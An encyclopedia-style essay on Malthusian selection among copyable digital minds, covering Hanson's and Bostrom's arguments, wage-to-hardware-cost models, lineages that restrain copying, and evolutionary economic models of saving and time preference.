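# Malthusian selection among digital minds and engineered humans

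## Malthus's model, natural selection and minds that can be copied

Malthusian selection among digital minds is a hypothesis about the long-run future that draws on economics and evolutionary theory. A digital mind is any mind that runs as software, conscious or not, including both reproductions of human brains and designed AI systems. Anyone with the hardware can copy software. If minds could be copied the same way, their number might grow faster than the wealth that supports them, until most could barely pay for their own upkeep. Competition would then favour some kinds of mind over others. A similar but slower process might occur among biological humans whose parents choose their genes.

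The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, applied Malthus's model to minds that run as software. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked what of value might be lost as such minds evolve, and described worlds full of intelligent activity but with little leisure, or no consciousness at all. He presents these worlds as possibilities, not predictions, to challenge what he calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution, having produced minds and civilisation, will keep producing things worth having.

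### Population against output

The economic half of the argument goes back to Thomas Robert Malthus (1766–1834), an English political economist and demographer. Income per head is output divided by population, so its growth rate is very nearly the difference between two others:

growth of income per head = growth of output − growth of population

If output grows by 3% a year and population by 1%, income per head grows by about 2% a year and doubles in about 35 years. If population grows by 3% and output by 1%, income per head halves in about the same time.

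In Malthus's theory, income affects births and deaths, which in turn affect income. When the poor become better off, more of their children survive, and the larger population drives income per person back down. Suppose a valley yields grain for 1,000 people at the lowest income on which they can live and replace themselves, and a better plough doubles the harvest. At first everyone has twice as much. If the population then grows by 1% a year, it reaches 2,000 in about 70 years, and each person is back at the old income.

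In Malthus's model, population grows until it reaches a Malthusian equilibrium, where the typical income is just enough to sustain the population at its current size. This income is called the subsistence level. For a digital mind, it would mainly cover hardware rent, energy and communications. Malthus was less gloomy than his reputation suggests. Bostrom points out that Malthus, in the second edition of his essay, called the prospects "far from being entirely disheartening".

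The last two centuries went even better than that. In *The Future of Humanity*, written around 2007, Bostrom put growth over the previous three decades at about 3% a year for the world economy and just over 1% for world population. Technology accounts for the growth in output. Bostrom gives two reasons for the slow growth of population.

Two things slow human population growth. The first is that people do not want as many children as they could have. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as they allowed, and hardly anyone does. Couples in rich countries have far fewer children than they could support, even though welfare programmes would keep alive any they could not. Evolution gave humans desires for sex and for bringing up children, which used to lead to large families and no longer do. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, because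 human dispositions fit an environment that no longer exists. The second is biological, since a couple can produce only about one child a year, and the child takes about a decade and a half to reach sexual maturity.

Bostrom concludes that the escape from Malthus is temporary. If technology and society stayed as they are now, people would in time evolve a direct desire for descendants or an instinctive dislike of contraception, and cultures hostile to birth control, such as that of the Hutterites, might spread sooner. But technology and society are still changing. Hanson accepts the evolutionary reasoning and still thinks it hardly matters for ordinary humans in the near term, because a few centuries are only about a dozen generations. If economic growth kept accelerating as it has in the past, it would soon outpace the fastest rate at which women can bear children. Slow reproduction would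 then be enough to keep income per person rising, even if people wanted enormous families, at least until artificial wombs arrived or raw materials and new knowledge ran short.

### Natural selection

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that their offspring inherit some of the variation, and that the variation affects how fast they multiply. A scar does not meet the second condition because children do not inherit it, and a heritable quirk of the fingerprint presumably does not meet the third. When all three conditions hold, the make-up of the population changes without anyone intending it.

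Fitness, in this sense, is the rate at which a type multiplies in a given environment. It does not measure worth, and a type that is fit in one environment may die out in another. The selection advantage, written *s*, is the difference between the growth rates of two types. If one type grows by 3% a year and another by 2%, the first has an advantage of one percentage point a year, and after *t* years the ratio of the first to the second has grown by a factor of roughly e^(*st*). The second type's share of the total therefore shrinks toward zero, even though both types are growing.

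Malthus's mechanism and natural selection can each operate without the other. A population of identical minds could fall to subsistence with no variation for selection to act on, and selection can change a population even as it grows richer every year. But poverty strengthens selection, because when nobody has anything to spare, a small difference in what individuals earn or spend determines who can afford to reproduce.

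### What copying changes

The digital minds that Hanson and Bostrom discuss are mostly emulations, which they call uploads. An emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular scanned human brain. In Bostrom's outline, technicians would freeze a brain, slice it, scan the slices and use image-processing software to rebuild a three-dimensional map of the neurons, their connections and the strengths of those connections. They would then combine the map with models of how each basic element behaves and run it on a large enough computer. Nobody would have to understand how the brain produces thought. Hanson compares the job to porting a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as they know the language it is written in.

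Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, distinguish a simulation, which need only match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which matches them by reproducing the internal causes at some chosen level of detail. In their example, a language model trained on someone's diary may write just like the diarist, but when asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The difference matters for inheritance because only an emulation could reliably carry a person's dispositions into situations that the person never wrote about. Hanson claims only that an emulation would act as if it had feelings, which is a separate question from whether it would have them.

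To copy an emulation, an operator reads out its state and writes it into new hardware while the original keeps running. The two minds are identical at first, then diverge as their experiences differ. A human child starts from a mixture of two people's genes, takes years to grow up and more years to learn a trade, and may end up sharing few of its parents' values. In Hanson's example, a copy of a contract lawyer is a contract lawyer from the first day, with the original's training, memories and attitude to work.

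Copying therefore removes almost all of the biological limit on population growth. Bostrom thinks a population of uploads could double in days or less, while Hanson says growth is limited by how fast factories can make hardware and who will pay for it. Preferences also limit growth less, because copies can be made without anyone wanting offspring. Hanson's lawyer does not care whether more people like her exist, but someone else offers to pay for the copy. The copy can also repay a loan out of its wages, an arrangement few lenders would accept for a baby.

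If output doubled every year, which is a very generous assumption, and digital minds doubled every month, then after twelve months there would be twice the output for 4,096 times as many minds, and income per head would be 1/2,048 of what it was. In practice, population growth would stall long before then, since a mind that cannot pay for its hardware does not run. Bostrom adds that a guaranteed minimum income with unlimited copying would bankrupt any state. Settling space would not solve the problem, he argues, because even expansion at the speed of light adds resources only at a rate proportional to the square of the time elapsed, which exponential growth eventually overtakes.

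The example assumes that output doesn't depend on the number of minds, but copies would work and add to it. Hanson expects total wealth to rise as they multiply, and he notes that knowledge seems to grow faster in larger populations. Malthus's result still holds as long as output grows by a smaller percentage than the number of minds. If each new copy brought in more than the average income, through its work and its discoveries, copying would make everyone richer.

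An engineered human is a biological human whose genes someone chose or altered by selecting among embryos, editing DNA or using some later technique. Such a child still needs a pregnancy, a childhood and an education, and artificial wombs would remove only the need for pregnancy. Engineering affects variation and inheritance, because parents could pick traits that their children would rarely get by chance, but it leaves the length of a generation about the same.

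As of late 2026, nobody is close to emulating a human. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest map of a brain, which belongs to a male fruit fly and contains just over 166,000 neurons. A human brain has 86 billion, and Zanichelli and colleagues count about one cubic millimetre of it as mapped. The fly work is still impressive. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues took the measured wiring of a female fly's brain and nerve cord and, without any training, coupled it to a simulated body by two fixed rules. The virtual fly reached 95% of the odour sources in its arenas, but only 18% when the wiring was shuffled. The shuffled control answers a doubt about an earlier virtual fly, described in Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), which used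 trained controllers to move its legs. Critics in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* objected that a random network might have done as well, and one group trained a worm's wiring to walk a fly's body. Eon Systems acknowledges that its model largely lacks learning, hormonal changes and internal state. In *CerebroSim* (2026), Feng, Lyu and colleagues ran 86 billion simulated neurons on a supercomputer, but they derived the wiring from magnetic resonance scans, so the model matches a human brain in size without reproducing any particular person's connections. The McGovern Institute reports an estimate of 10 to 15 years for a map of the mouse brain. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes a path to one in about five years, and forecasts a running human brain within the next few decades.

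Emulations may therefore arrive too late to play the role Hanson gave them. He assumed that designing intelligence from scratch would be so hard that emulations would come first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* argues that emulations are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at cognitive work. If that is right, almost all of the Malthusian half of the argument still holds, because a designed system is as easy to copy as an emulation. But predictions about which human temperaments would spread become much less relevant, and the dispositions that developers build into their systems matter more.

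### The chain of premises

The whole argument needs five premises:

1. Population outgrows wealth, so that the typical income falls towards subsistence.
2. Types of mind differ, and they pass on their differences.
3. The differences affect how fast the types multiply.
4. The environment holds still long enough for the faster types to take over.
5. Nobody stops the process.

If all five hold, most minds will eventually belong to the types that multiply fastest when money is short, whatever their other traits.

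The premise about wealth depends partly on the other premises. Hanson says an explosion of copies could end when almost no capable upload thinks another copy is worth making at the going wage, or only when copies can no longer earn enough to live on. With the values people typically have today, it would end at the first point, well above subsistence, because few people who would make productive uploads are willing to live that poorly. Hanson expects selection to keep pushing wages down, because the few who accept low wages supply most of the next round of copies and their values become typical. Anyone who doubts that willingness to live poorly varies and is inherited therefore also has reason to doubt that wages will fall to subsistence.

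Inheritance is the condition for natural selection that emulations most clearly meet, but exact copying creates no variation. Variation has to come from differences among the people scanned, diverging experience or deliberate changes to the software.

It is harder to judge whether the environment would be stable enough for selection to adapt minds to it. Hanson thinks the world now changes too fast for human evolution to keep up, and that copying minds would let selection catch up. But minds that run faster than human brains might also change their world faster, so a trait that is useful one year may be useless the next.

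Hanson and Bostrom have fairly similar views on whether anyone could stop the process. Hanson expected a ban on uploading in one country to shift the work to another unless there were a world government or strong treaties. Bostrom argues that if evolution does tend in a bad direction, only a singleton could redirect it. A singleton is a world order with one decision-making power at the highest level, not necessarily a government. They disagree about whether anyone should want to stop the process. Bostrom thinks the result could be an existential disaster. Hanson replies, in effect, that uploads who copy themselves into poverty have shown that they prefer many poorer copies to one rich one, much as parents accept the expense of children. That defence depends on the copies inheriting the original's values almost perfectly, since they have to live on the low wages but had no say in the decision.

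## How copying pushes wages down to the cost of hardware

The number of minds can grow faster than the wealth that supports them only if someone keeps paying for new ones as wages fall. Hanson uses a contract lawyer to show who would pay and why they would continue even after wages fell below a comfortable level.

### The lawyer and her copies

An investor offers to pay for a copy of the lawyer. To simplify, Hanson assumes the original keeps whatever only one person can have, such as her job, her spouse or a painting, so the copy starts without them. The lawyer agrees if she believes the copy would find its life worth living, which for her depends on whether its income would cover some minimum standard of living.

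Suppose contract lawyers earn $100 a day, a mind's upkeep costs $10 a day including repayments on the loan for its hardware, and the lawyer would accept living on $12 a day. She readily agrees to the first copy. Each copy takes on some legal work, which lowers the wage, and the investor repeats the offer at $90, $50 and $20. She keeps agreeing until the wage reaches $12.

The other lawyers' preferences hardly matter. If 999 of them refuse to make copies that would earn less than $30, they stop copying at $30 and she continues. The wage ends up near the lowest that any capable lawyer will accept. The total number of lawyers grows, but many of the others leave the profession, and copies of her make up a large fraction of those who remain. Hanson's argument requires only a few people like her, enough that they cannot conspire to keep wages up.

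The same process can happen in trades that no emulation has learned. If the wage exceeds an emulation's minimum by enough to repay the cost of training, an investor can lend for the training too. In a later talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) adds that most of his predictions hold whether a new copy receives its resources as a gift or a loan.

### The wage formula

In io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, an interview, Hanson gives a formula for the wage in any type of job:

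wage = cost of renting and running the hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies) + extra payoff needed to get two productive emulations to compete

The part of the wage that covers training shrinks as employers use more copies. Suppose it costs $10 million to train a specialist whose copies will each work for 1,000 days. If employers want 1,000 copies, training adds $10 a day to the wage. If they want a million, it adds one cent. Rare specialisms would therefore pay more than common ones, even with identical hardware.

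The last term covers what a lineage can charge above its costs when it is the only one in its trade. A rival might hesitate to spend $10 million on training if it expected the price to collapse once it entered, so the job has to pay something extra. The term also includes the $2 a day that the lawyer wants above her upkeep.

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, estimates that once 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. If hardware and utilities cost $10 a day, almost all wages would be no more than about $40 a day.

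Skilled emulations would earn little more than unskilled ones. Hanson writes, in a passage of the book reprinted on the economics site Econlib, that the most skilled emulation is as easy to copy as any other, so skill is no longer scarce. Employers today hire fewer lawyers relative to janitors partly because lawyers cost more. With that difference mostly gone, employers of emulations would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors. Some emulations, which Hanson calls open source, might let anyone run them for any job for the price of the hardware. He expects other workers to earn only as much more as their extra ability is worth.

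### Free entry and fixed factors

The argument combines two causes of low wages that are easy to confuse. One is free entry. Anyone may print a novel that is out of copyright, so a paperback sells for little more than the cost of making and distributing it, even though neither paper nor readers are scarce. Similarly, if anyone can add a worker to the market for $10 a day, wages above $10 attract more workers, which pushes wages back toward $10.

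The other cause is a fixed factor, something production needs but nobody can make more of. In the grain valley of Malthus's theory, the fixed factor was land. Nobody there raised workers for profit, but as families grew, each had less land to work and each extra worker added less to the harvest.

Suppose 100 workers earn $100 a day each, using a fixed amount of tools, buildings and land. If the labour market is competitive and output is proportional to the square root of the number of workers, the wage is inversely proportional to that square root. A hundredfold increase, to 10,000 workers, then cuts the wage to $10 a day but raises the total wage bill tenfold, from $10,000 to $100,000 a day. A workforce that doubles every month grows a hundredfold in about 6.6 months.

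The power of minus one half is only an assumption, and it makes wages fall quickly as workers are added. In *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, Barnett (2025) uses a production function in which the exponents on labour, capital and land add up to one. If capital grows in proportion to labour and only land stays fixed, the wage varies as the number of workers to the power of minus land's exponent. If that exponent is 0.05, so that landowners receive 5% of output, a hundredfold increase in workers cuts the wage by only about a fifth. Cutting it to a tenth would take 10^20 times as many workers.

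Wages therefore depend on whether everything else used in production can grow as fast as the number of minds. Barnett thinks factories and roads might lag far behind at first, since doubling the American railway network would be a huge job, whereas the world's computing capacity doubles every few years. Better technology could offset this and keep wages rising for many years, but Barnett doubts that it can do so forever. Growth of just 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

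*The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* (Trammell, 2025) shows that cheap machine labour need not lower wages if there is no fixed factor. Trammell argues that when the whole economy can expand in proportion, a kilowatt-hour that lets a robot do a day's work is worth as much as that work, and the power company will charge accordingly. Free entry makes the wage equal to the cost of a machine worker, but this may happen because the cost rises, not because the wage falls.

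In one of Trammell's models, capital can serve either as robots or as equipment that makes humans and robots more productive. Wages rise if a robot takes a great deal of capital to build, because the extra output pays for a lot of new equipment, but they fall if it takes very little. In another, capital can either help people work or produce goods without them. As the second use improves, firms move capital into it and leave people with fewer tools, so wages can fall towards zero even when no resource is in fixed supply. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) reaches a related result for an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. Output grows in proportion to computing power, and a worker's wage converges to what the computing power needed to do the same work could earn elsewhere.

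Hanson's forecast therefore relies on factories that can make hardware quickly and cheaply. Demand for AI chips still exceeds supply, according to a November 2026 overview listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million frontier AI agents at once, or billions if the agents used efficient open models. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about thirteenfold a year. A chip shortage can keep hardware rents high for a while, but such a rapid fall in costs favours Hanson's assumption.

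### When machines help workers and when they replace them

For two centuries machines have mostly raised wages. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, tries to explain how they could do that for so long and then do the reverse. His simplest model has the production function

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Here Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital. The exponents add up to less than one, so doubling labour and both kinds of capital less than doubles output. Ordinary computers complement labour, because more of them make each worker more productive. Machine intelligence counts as part of L, because it can do whatever a human worker does.

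While computers are expensive, nobody buys one to replace a worker. All labour is human, and the wage rises with output per person. As computers get cheaper, there comes a point when a machine worker earns as much for its owner as an ordinary computer does. Investors then build both, and from that point the wage follows the price of hardware:

wage = (interest rate + yearly rate at which computer prices fall) × price of the hardware

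The bracket contains the interest on the money spent and the machine's loss of value, both of which an owner has to recover each year. If hardware costs $10,000, the interest rate is 5%, and computer prices halve every two years (a continuous decline of about 35% a year), the wage is about $4,000 a year. Two years later it is about $2,000, for both humans and machines. Interest rates might well be higher in a booming economy, which would raise both figures, but wages would still fall unless rates kept climbing rapidly.

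Hanson gives labour an exponent of 0.25, ordinary computers 0.02 and other capital 0.5. He assumes that the human population grows by 1.5% a year, general technology improves by 1% a year and computer prices halve every two years. Without machine intelligence, output grows by a familiar 4.3% a year. With it, output grows by 45% a year, doubling every 18 months, and wages fall by 35% a year. Because labour's share of output stays constant, the number of minds must grow by about 80% a year (also compounded continuously), doubling roughly every ten months. This is much slower than the monthly doubling in the example above, but income per mind still falls quickly.

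The switch from computers helping workers to replacing them is too abrupt to be realistic, so Hanson also ranks all jobs by the advantage that humans have over computers. Computers take the jobs where that advantage is smallest, and take more as they get cheaper. Every job done well makes the other jobs more valuable. The human wage is then proportional to output per human multiplied by the share of jobs that humans still do. If that share falls from 80% to 40% while output per human triples, the wage rises by half. If the share then falls from 40% to 1% while output per human rises tenfold, the wage falls by three quarters. Computers could go from 25% to 75% of jobs in four years if computer prices halve every two years, output per human grows by 22% a year, and the human advantage is three times as large in the job three quarters of the way up the ranking as in the job a quarter of the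 way up.

In this model, human wages don't fall to the cost of hardware if the human advantage in the last few jobs has no limit, or if rich owners insist on being served by real people. In the simple model, if exclusively human work keeps an exponent of 0.05, human wages rise with output, and the economy doubles every 27 months instead of every 18. Under either exception, the pay of digital minds still follows the price of computers.

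In late 2026, machines were probably still helping workers rather than replacing them, at least in demanding office work. Epoch AI tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

### Who gets the gain

Hanson told a doubtful audience that wages can fall while the economy grows rapidly, because the number of workers rises faster than the wage falls. In the example with 100 workers, output is $20,000 a day. Workers receive half, and the owners of tools, buildings and land receive the other half. After the number of workers increases a hundredfold, output is $200,000 a day and each half is $100,000. Each of the 10,000 workers now earns $10 a day and spends all of it on upkeep. The 100 original workers together earn $9,000 a day less than before, while the owners earn $90,000 more.

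The owners could therefore compensate the original workers ten times over, though the market doesn't require them to. A person who began with one worker's wage and a hundredth of the property goes from $200 a day to $1,010. Someone with only the wage goes from $100 to $10, below subsistence for almost any biological human. Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that human wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. These odds apply only to wages, and people may also have dividends, welfare payments or charity to live on.

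Lenders earn high returns early on. A copy that costs $10 a day to run and earns $100 leaves $90 to divide between the copy and its lender. Once the wage has fallen to $10, new loans pay only ordinary interest. Hanson thinks there would be little profit in enslaving emulations at that point, because an owner can take only what a worker earns above its upkeep.

Hanson argues that most ordinary people could be better off if they owned a broad mix of assets, including shares in the firms that lend to emulations. Someone whose wealth is mostly their own training, or a single house, would be at much greater risk. In Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, the economist Bryan Caplan says he agrees almost completely with Hanson about a world in which humans consume far more than they need to survive, while intelligent machines that vastly outnumber them earn only enough to survive. Average income across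 all minds would be very low in such a world even if no human was poor.

This also explains why Trammell and Hanson seem to disagree about labour's share of income. Trammell reports that in almost any economic model, full automation greatly reduces the share of output that goes to wages. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects that share to rise because he counts emulations as workers. Most of what Trammell would call income from capital, Hanson counts as wages, even if it goes straight to the owner of the hardware.

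### Where copying stops

Copying could stop at what Hanson calls a values limit, set by what emulations will accept, or at a subsistence limit, set by what they need. In the example, if every worker insisted on $30 a day, copying would stop at about 1,100 workers, after three and a half months of doubling. If one capable worker accepted $12, copying would continue until there were about 6,900 workers, most of them copies of that one. At $10, the number would reach 10,000 and could go no higher. A small change in what the least demanding worker will accept greatly changes the number of minds.

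The subsistence limit can be higher than the cost of renting a processor. Hanson places it where a cut in the standard of living would reduce a worker's productivity, and therefore its wage, so much that it could not afford even the lower standard. If an emulation earns $10, spends $1 of it on rest, and would earn $2 less without that rest, giving it up would leave the emulation $1 poorer, so the rest is part of subsistence.

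The figure also depends on how emulations divide their time between work and rest. One that works for eight hours and rests for sixteen needs hardware for all twenty-four. Hanson told io9 that a copy that works for eight hours and then ends needs only a third as much hardware per hour of work. He expects the cost of hardware to be proportional to speed, so running minds more slowly wouldn't make their work cheaper, since a mind at half speed would cost half as much and get half as much done.

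A designed AI system might not require any minimum income, so its values would set no lower limit on its wage. If it does not care what it is paid, only its running costs and its owner's profit keep its price above zero.

### Lineages that hold back

A lineage, or family of copies, could put one member in charge of all copying and limit its numbers to protect its wage. Hanson expects some lineages to do this to recover the cost of training. In *The Age of Em* he adds that copies would trust their own lineage more than people now trust their families, and that each lineage would negotiate over labour as a unit. Lineages would hold together much more easily than trade unions do.

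Wages could fall a long way even if a single lineage supplied all the labour and could limit its own copying. Suppose the lineage in the example wanted the largest possible total surplus over upkeep. With 100 workers, the surplus would be $9,000 a day. The lineage would keep copying until it had 2,500 workers earning $20 a day each, with a total surplus of $25,000. The wage would have fallen by four fifths, but the extra workers would add more to the total surplus than the lower wage took away. The lineage would stop copying at a higher wage if employers were less willing to take on extra workers as pay fell, or if it cared more about each member's comfort than about the total surplus.

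Few lineages would have a monopoly, however. A rival only has to be good enough at the job and willing to copy itself, and open-source workers are available to everyone at the price of hardware. Restraint in copying would work best in small specialisms that are expensive to learn, and would also survive in trades that reward variety. Hanson admits that a large family of copies may think too much alike to do well at creative work, but he suspects that being interchangeable would help it build a reputation in contract law. In the Econlib passage, he assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves and that they have not organised to avoid competing.

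### How fast the economy could absorb them

A factory can make a million brains faster than the economy can create a million jobs. Hanson concedes that every job is a little different and that people learn most of a job by watching and working with colleagues. The first emulations would have human colleagues and would manage machinery built for human speeds, so they would gain little from thinking a hundred times faster. Whole communities of emulations could standardise on a higher speed only once emulations made up a large part of the economy. Asked in 2012 whether an economy could survive such rapid change, Hanson answered that its capacity to cope with change would limit its growth.

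The monthly doubling in the example is therefore much too fast for the early years. If wages take decades to fall, other things have time to change. But slow absorption of new minds doesn't obviously protect workers, because the shortages that make new minds hard to employ also make each one worth less. Marginal Revolution's *A new economic model of AI and automation* (2026) quotes a model in which intelligence and physical production complement each other. However fast AI grows, extra intelligence adds less and less, because physical capital does not get cheaper at the same rate. Automation takes over intellectual tasks first and pushes people towards physical ones. In the main simulation, wages rise and then fall.

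### Bread and flowers

One weakness of the Malthusian model, even for ordinary human populations, is that it treats income as a single thing that both keeps people alive and makes life pleasant. *If Not Malthusian, Then Why?* (Wu 2015) divides income into bread, which feeds a larger population, and flowers, which people enjoy but which hardly affect their numbers. More exactly, one good is a luxury relative to another if it adds more to a person's welfare for each unit of population growth it causes. Beef is a luxury compared with potatoes, but not with diamonds.

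Suppose a family needs ten sacks of grain to replace itself, and a valley produces 1,000 sacks and 500 bunches of flowers. It supports 100 families, each with ten sacks and five bunches. If the flower harvest doubles, each family has ten bunches and the population does not grow. If the grain harvest doubles instead, the valley eventually supports 200 families, each with ten sacks and only two and a half bunches. Population growth keeps grain per family constant, so welfare depends on the ratio of flowers to grain. Wu uses this to explain why Romans lived well, since markets and courts helped industry more than farming, and why early farmers lived worse than the hunters and gatherers before them. *Entertaining Malthus* (Dutta, Levine and colleagues, 2018) develops the same idea with a Malthusian limit that applies only to food.

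If luxury production had improved even slightly faster than food production, living standards would have risen over thousands of years. Wu proposes that migration kept them from rising. People move from places rich in bread to places rich in flowers, and they bring their technologies and customs. The pleasant places have more deaths than births and fill up with newcomers, so the habits of the crowded places spread. In Wu's simulations, a tiny bias in migration is enough to cancel a strong tendency towards growth.

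A digital mind's necessities are hardware, energy and communications, and some of its luxuries could be very cheap. Hanson told io9 that spectacular virtual surroundings would cost little compared with running the brain that enjoys them, and that no emulation need feel hunger or physical pain. So a subsistence income would not, by itself, make an emulation's life miserable.

But copying changes how luxuries survive. Wu's families keep their flowers because no outsider can replace those families with ones that do without. An investor can do that with emulations. If one lineage wants $3 a day for luxuries on top of $10 for upkeep, and another does the same work for $10, the investor will finance copies of the second. Luxuries last if they cost almost nothing per copy or make the worker more productive. Free time is harder to keep because a mind uses as much hardware at leisure as at work. Hanson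 expects emulations to work perhaps twelve hours of each day they experience.

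## Models of which preferences selection favours

A lineage that does without luxuries can spend the money on more copies, invest it in equipment or training, lend it out, or stake it on a risky venture. Since about 1990, economists have worked out which of these choices would make a human family or a fortune grow fastest. Several of their models fit copyable minds better than they fit humans.

Most economics takes people's preferences as given. *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior* (Robson and Robalino, 2025) surveys models that instead start with types of people who behave differently and calculate how fast each type multiplies. The behaviour of the fastest-multiplying type shows which preferences would survive. People in these models need not want descendants, as long as their choices produce them.

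### Saving by the golden rule

Hansson and Stuart (1990), in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences*, applied this method to saving between generations. (Ingemar Hansson is a different economist from Robin Hanson.) In their model, population grows until resources limit it. The surviving type saves by the golden rule, which gives every generation the highest consumption per person that all generations can have equally. Its members act as if they were adding up welfare per person across present and future generations without discounting later ones. The population reaches the largest size the environment can sustain.

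Suppose a person with *k* units of capital produces 20√*k* units of output, and capital wears out within a generation. If each person leaves 100 units to one successor, output is 200 and each generation consumes 100. No other bequest allows every generation to consume more. Another type of person gives the next generation half as much weight as their own. They add to their bequest only while each extra unit yields at least two units of output, so they leave 25 units. The first generation to do this consumes 175 units, and every later one consumes 75.

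Suppose also that 75 units are just enough for a person to raise one successor. A population of these discounters is then in Malthusian equilibrium. If a few golden-rule savers appear, they have 100 units each and can raise more children. As they multiply, land per person shrinks and everyone's consumption falls. The savers' population stops growing when their consumption has fallen by a quarter, to 75 units each. By then the discounters have about 56 each, which is too little to replace themselves, so they die out. The land now supports more people, but each consumes 75 units, the same as the discounters did at the start.

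Hansson and Stuart also ask how the environment affects which preferences survive. According to the summary in Collins's *Natural selection and saving* (2013), they argue that a harsh environment keeps population sparse and selects for a taste for work and for accumulating capital. They suggest that this might explain why humans first escaped Malthusian poverty in regions with hard winters. Collins finds this hard to reconcile with the usual Malthusian model, in which productive societies are densely populated. The preferences might have formed when the first settlers arrived and changed little as the population grew.

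### Spending more on each child

Parents can also leave capital to the next generation as care and education. In *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth*, Galor and Moav (2002) describe a population whose members differ in how much weight they give to the number of their children and to each child's "quality", which includes earning ability. As in Malthus's model, people with higher incomes have more children. Galor and Moav argue that selection favours parents who invest more in each child over those who have the most babies, because children who receive more investment earn more and can afford larger families.

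In a simple example with no crowding and one parent per child, a parent with 10 units to spend can raise two children at 5 units each, or an average of 1.25 children at 8 units each. If children raised at 8 units have 20 units to spend as adults instead of 10, they can raise 2.5 children each at the same level of care. Their line has fewer descendants for three generations but more from the fourth, when it has about 19.5 against 16. Here the extra care doubles what a child can later spend. If it raised that by less than 60%, the parents who raise two children would have more descendants in the long run.

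In Galor and Moav's theory, Malthusian selection favours parents who invest more in each child. As these parents spread, technological progress speeds up and raises the return on education. Parents then have fewer children and educate them more, and the Malthusian era ends. Collins, Baer and Weber, in *Evolutionary Biology in Economics*, point out that the parents who invest more lose their evolutionary advantage in the modern part of the model, because they invest so much in each child that they have too few.

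Copying removes most of the conflict between the number and quality of offspring, because a lineage can spread the cost of training one mind over all its copies. So selection should still favour heavy investment in training. It's less clear that this investment would make digital minds rich, as Galor and Moav think it did for humans. Humans became richer partly because parents chose smaller families, but a lender can finance another skilled copy whether or not anyone wants a larger lineage.

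### How much patience

Giving all generations equal weight does not mean waiting indefinitely for a small return. In a growing population, offspring born now can have offspring of their own before a later birth takes place. Robson, Szentes and Iantchev (2012), in *The Evolutionary Basis of Time Preference*, use a simple model without sex to show how much a delay costs:

expected offspring next year that make up for one this year = yearly growth factor of the population ÷ chance of surviving the year

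If the population grows by 3% a year and 98% of adults survive each year, selection favours a rate of time preference, or discount rate on the future, of about 5% a year (1.03 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 1.05). This is roughly the sum of population growth and mortality. Hansson and Stuart's result fits the same pattern. According to Collins, savers in their model discount at the population's long-run growth rate, which Hansson and Stuart put at between zero and a few per cent a year, using European figures since 1500.

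Applying the formula to copies is an inference, but the arithmetic does not depend on biology. In Hanson's simple growth model, the number of minds grows at a continuously compounded rate of about 80% a year, which multiplies it by about 2.2 each year. A lineage that passed up one copy would need about 2.2 copies a year later to catch up, even if nobody deleted any copies. Once growth stopped, one later copy would be enough. Selection would therefore favour minds that seem very impatient during the boom and extremely patient afterwards.

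A type could cope with both phases by adjusting its patience. Robson and Robalino show that a type that can observe and respond to its environment outgrows any type with a fixed response. They compare this flexibility to that of red squirrels, which began breeding 18 days earlier when spruce cones became more abundant. But they expect it to evolve only after repeated exposure to each environment. Nobody's ancestors have lived through a boom in which the population more than doubled every year.

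### Half a parent's genes

The formula gives too low a discount rate for humans. Population growth must have averaged almost zero over 1.8 million years of human evolution, so the predicted rate is roughly the mortality rate. Robson and colleagues report estimates of hunter-gatherer mortality of about 1% a year at age ten and 4% at age sixty. People seem to discount the future faster than that, especially when they are young.

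The anthropologist Alan Rogers, in *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), proposed that sexual reproduction makes up the difference. A mother can use some resources now or invest them for her daughter, who will receive the return when she is as old as her mother is now. At that age the resources would do as much for the daughter as they would for the mother today. But the daughter has only an even chance of carrying any particular rare gene of her mother's. A gene that encourages such investments therefore spreads only if they at least double in a generation. With a generation of *T* years, population growth *ρ* and interest rate *i*, a mother breaks even when

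e^(*iT*) = 2e^(*ρT*), and so *i* = (ln 2)/*T* + *ρ*

In Taiwan in 1906, a generation was 28.9 years. With no population growth, the predicted interest rate is 0.693 ÷ 28.9, or 2.4% a year, which Rogers considers close to observed long-term rates after inflation. He also predicts that young adults should be less patient than their elders, especially over short delays. In one calculation, a woman of 20 discounts a benefit five years away by 5.9% a year and a benefit twenty years away by 3.2% a year.

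Robson and Szentes (2008) published a comment under the same title as Rogers's paper, arguing that Rogers's conclusion about the interest rate does not follow. A mother who saves for her newborn daughter at age 20 must wait 20 years for the daughter to reach that age, while a mother of 30 must wait 30. If both need their money to double in that time, the younger mother needs an interest rate of about 3.5% and the older about 2.3%, so no single market rate lets both break even. Robson and Szentes add that Rogers ignored the chance that the daughter dies before she benefits, and that he measured reproductive prospects as if all children were alike, though some inherit more than others. In their own example, the break-even return depends on how consumption affects survival at different ages.

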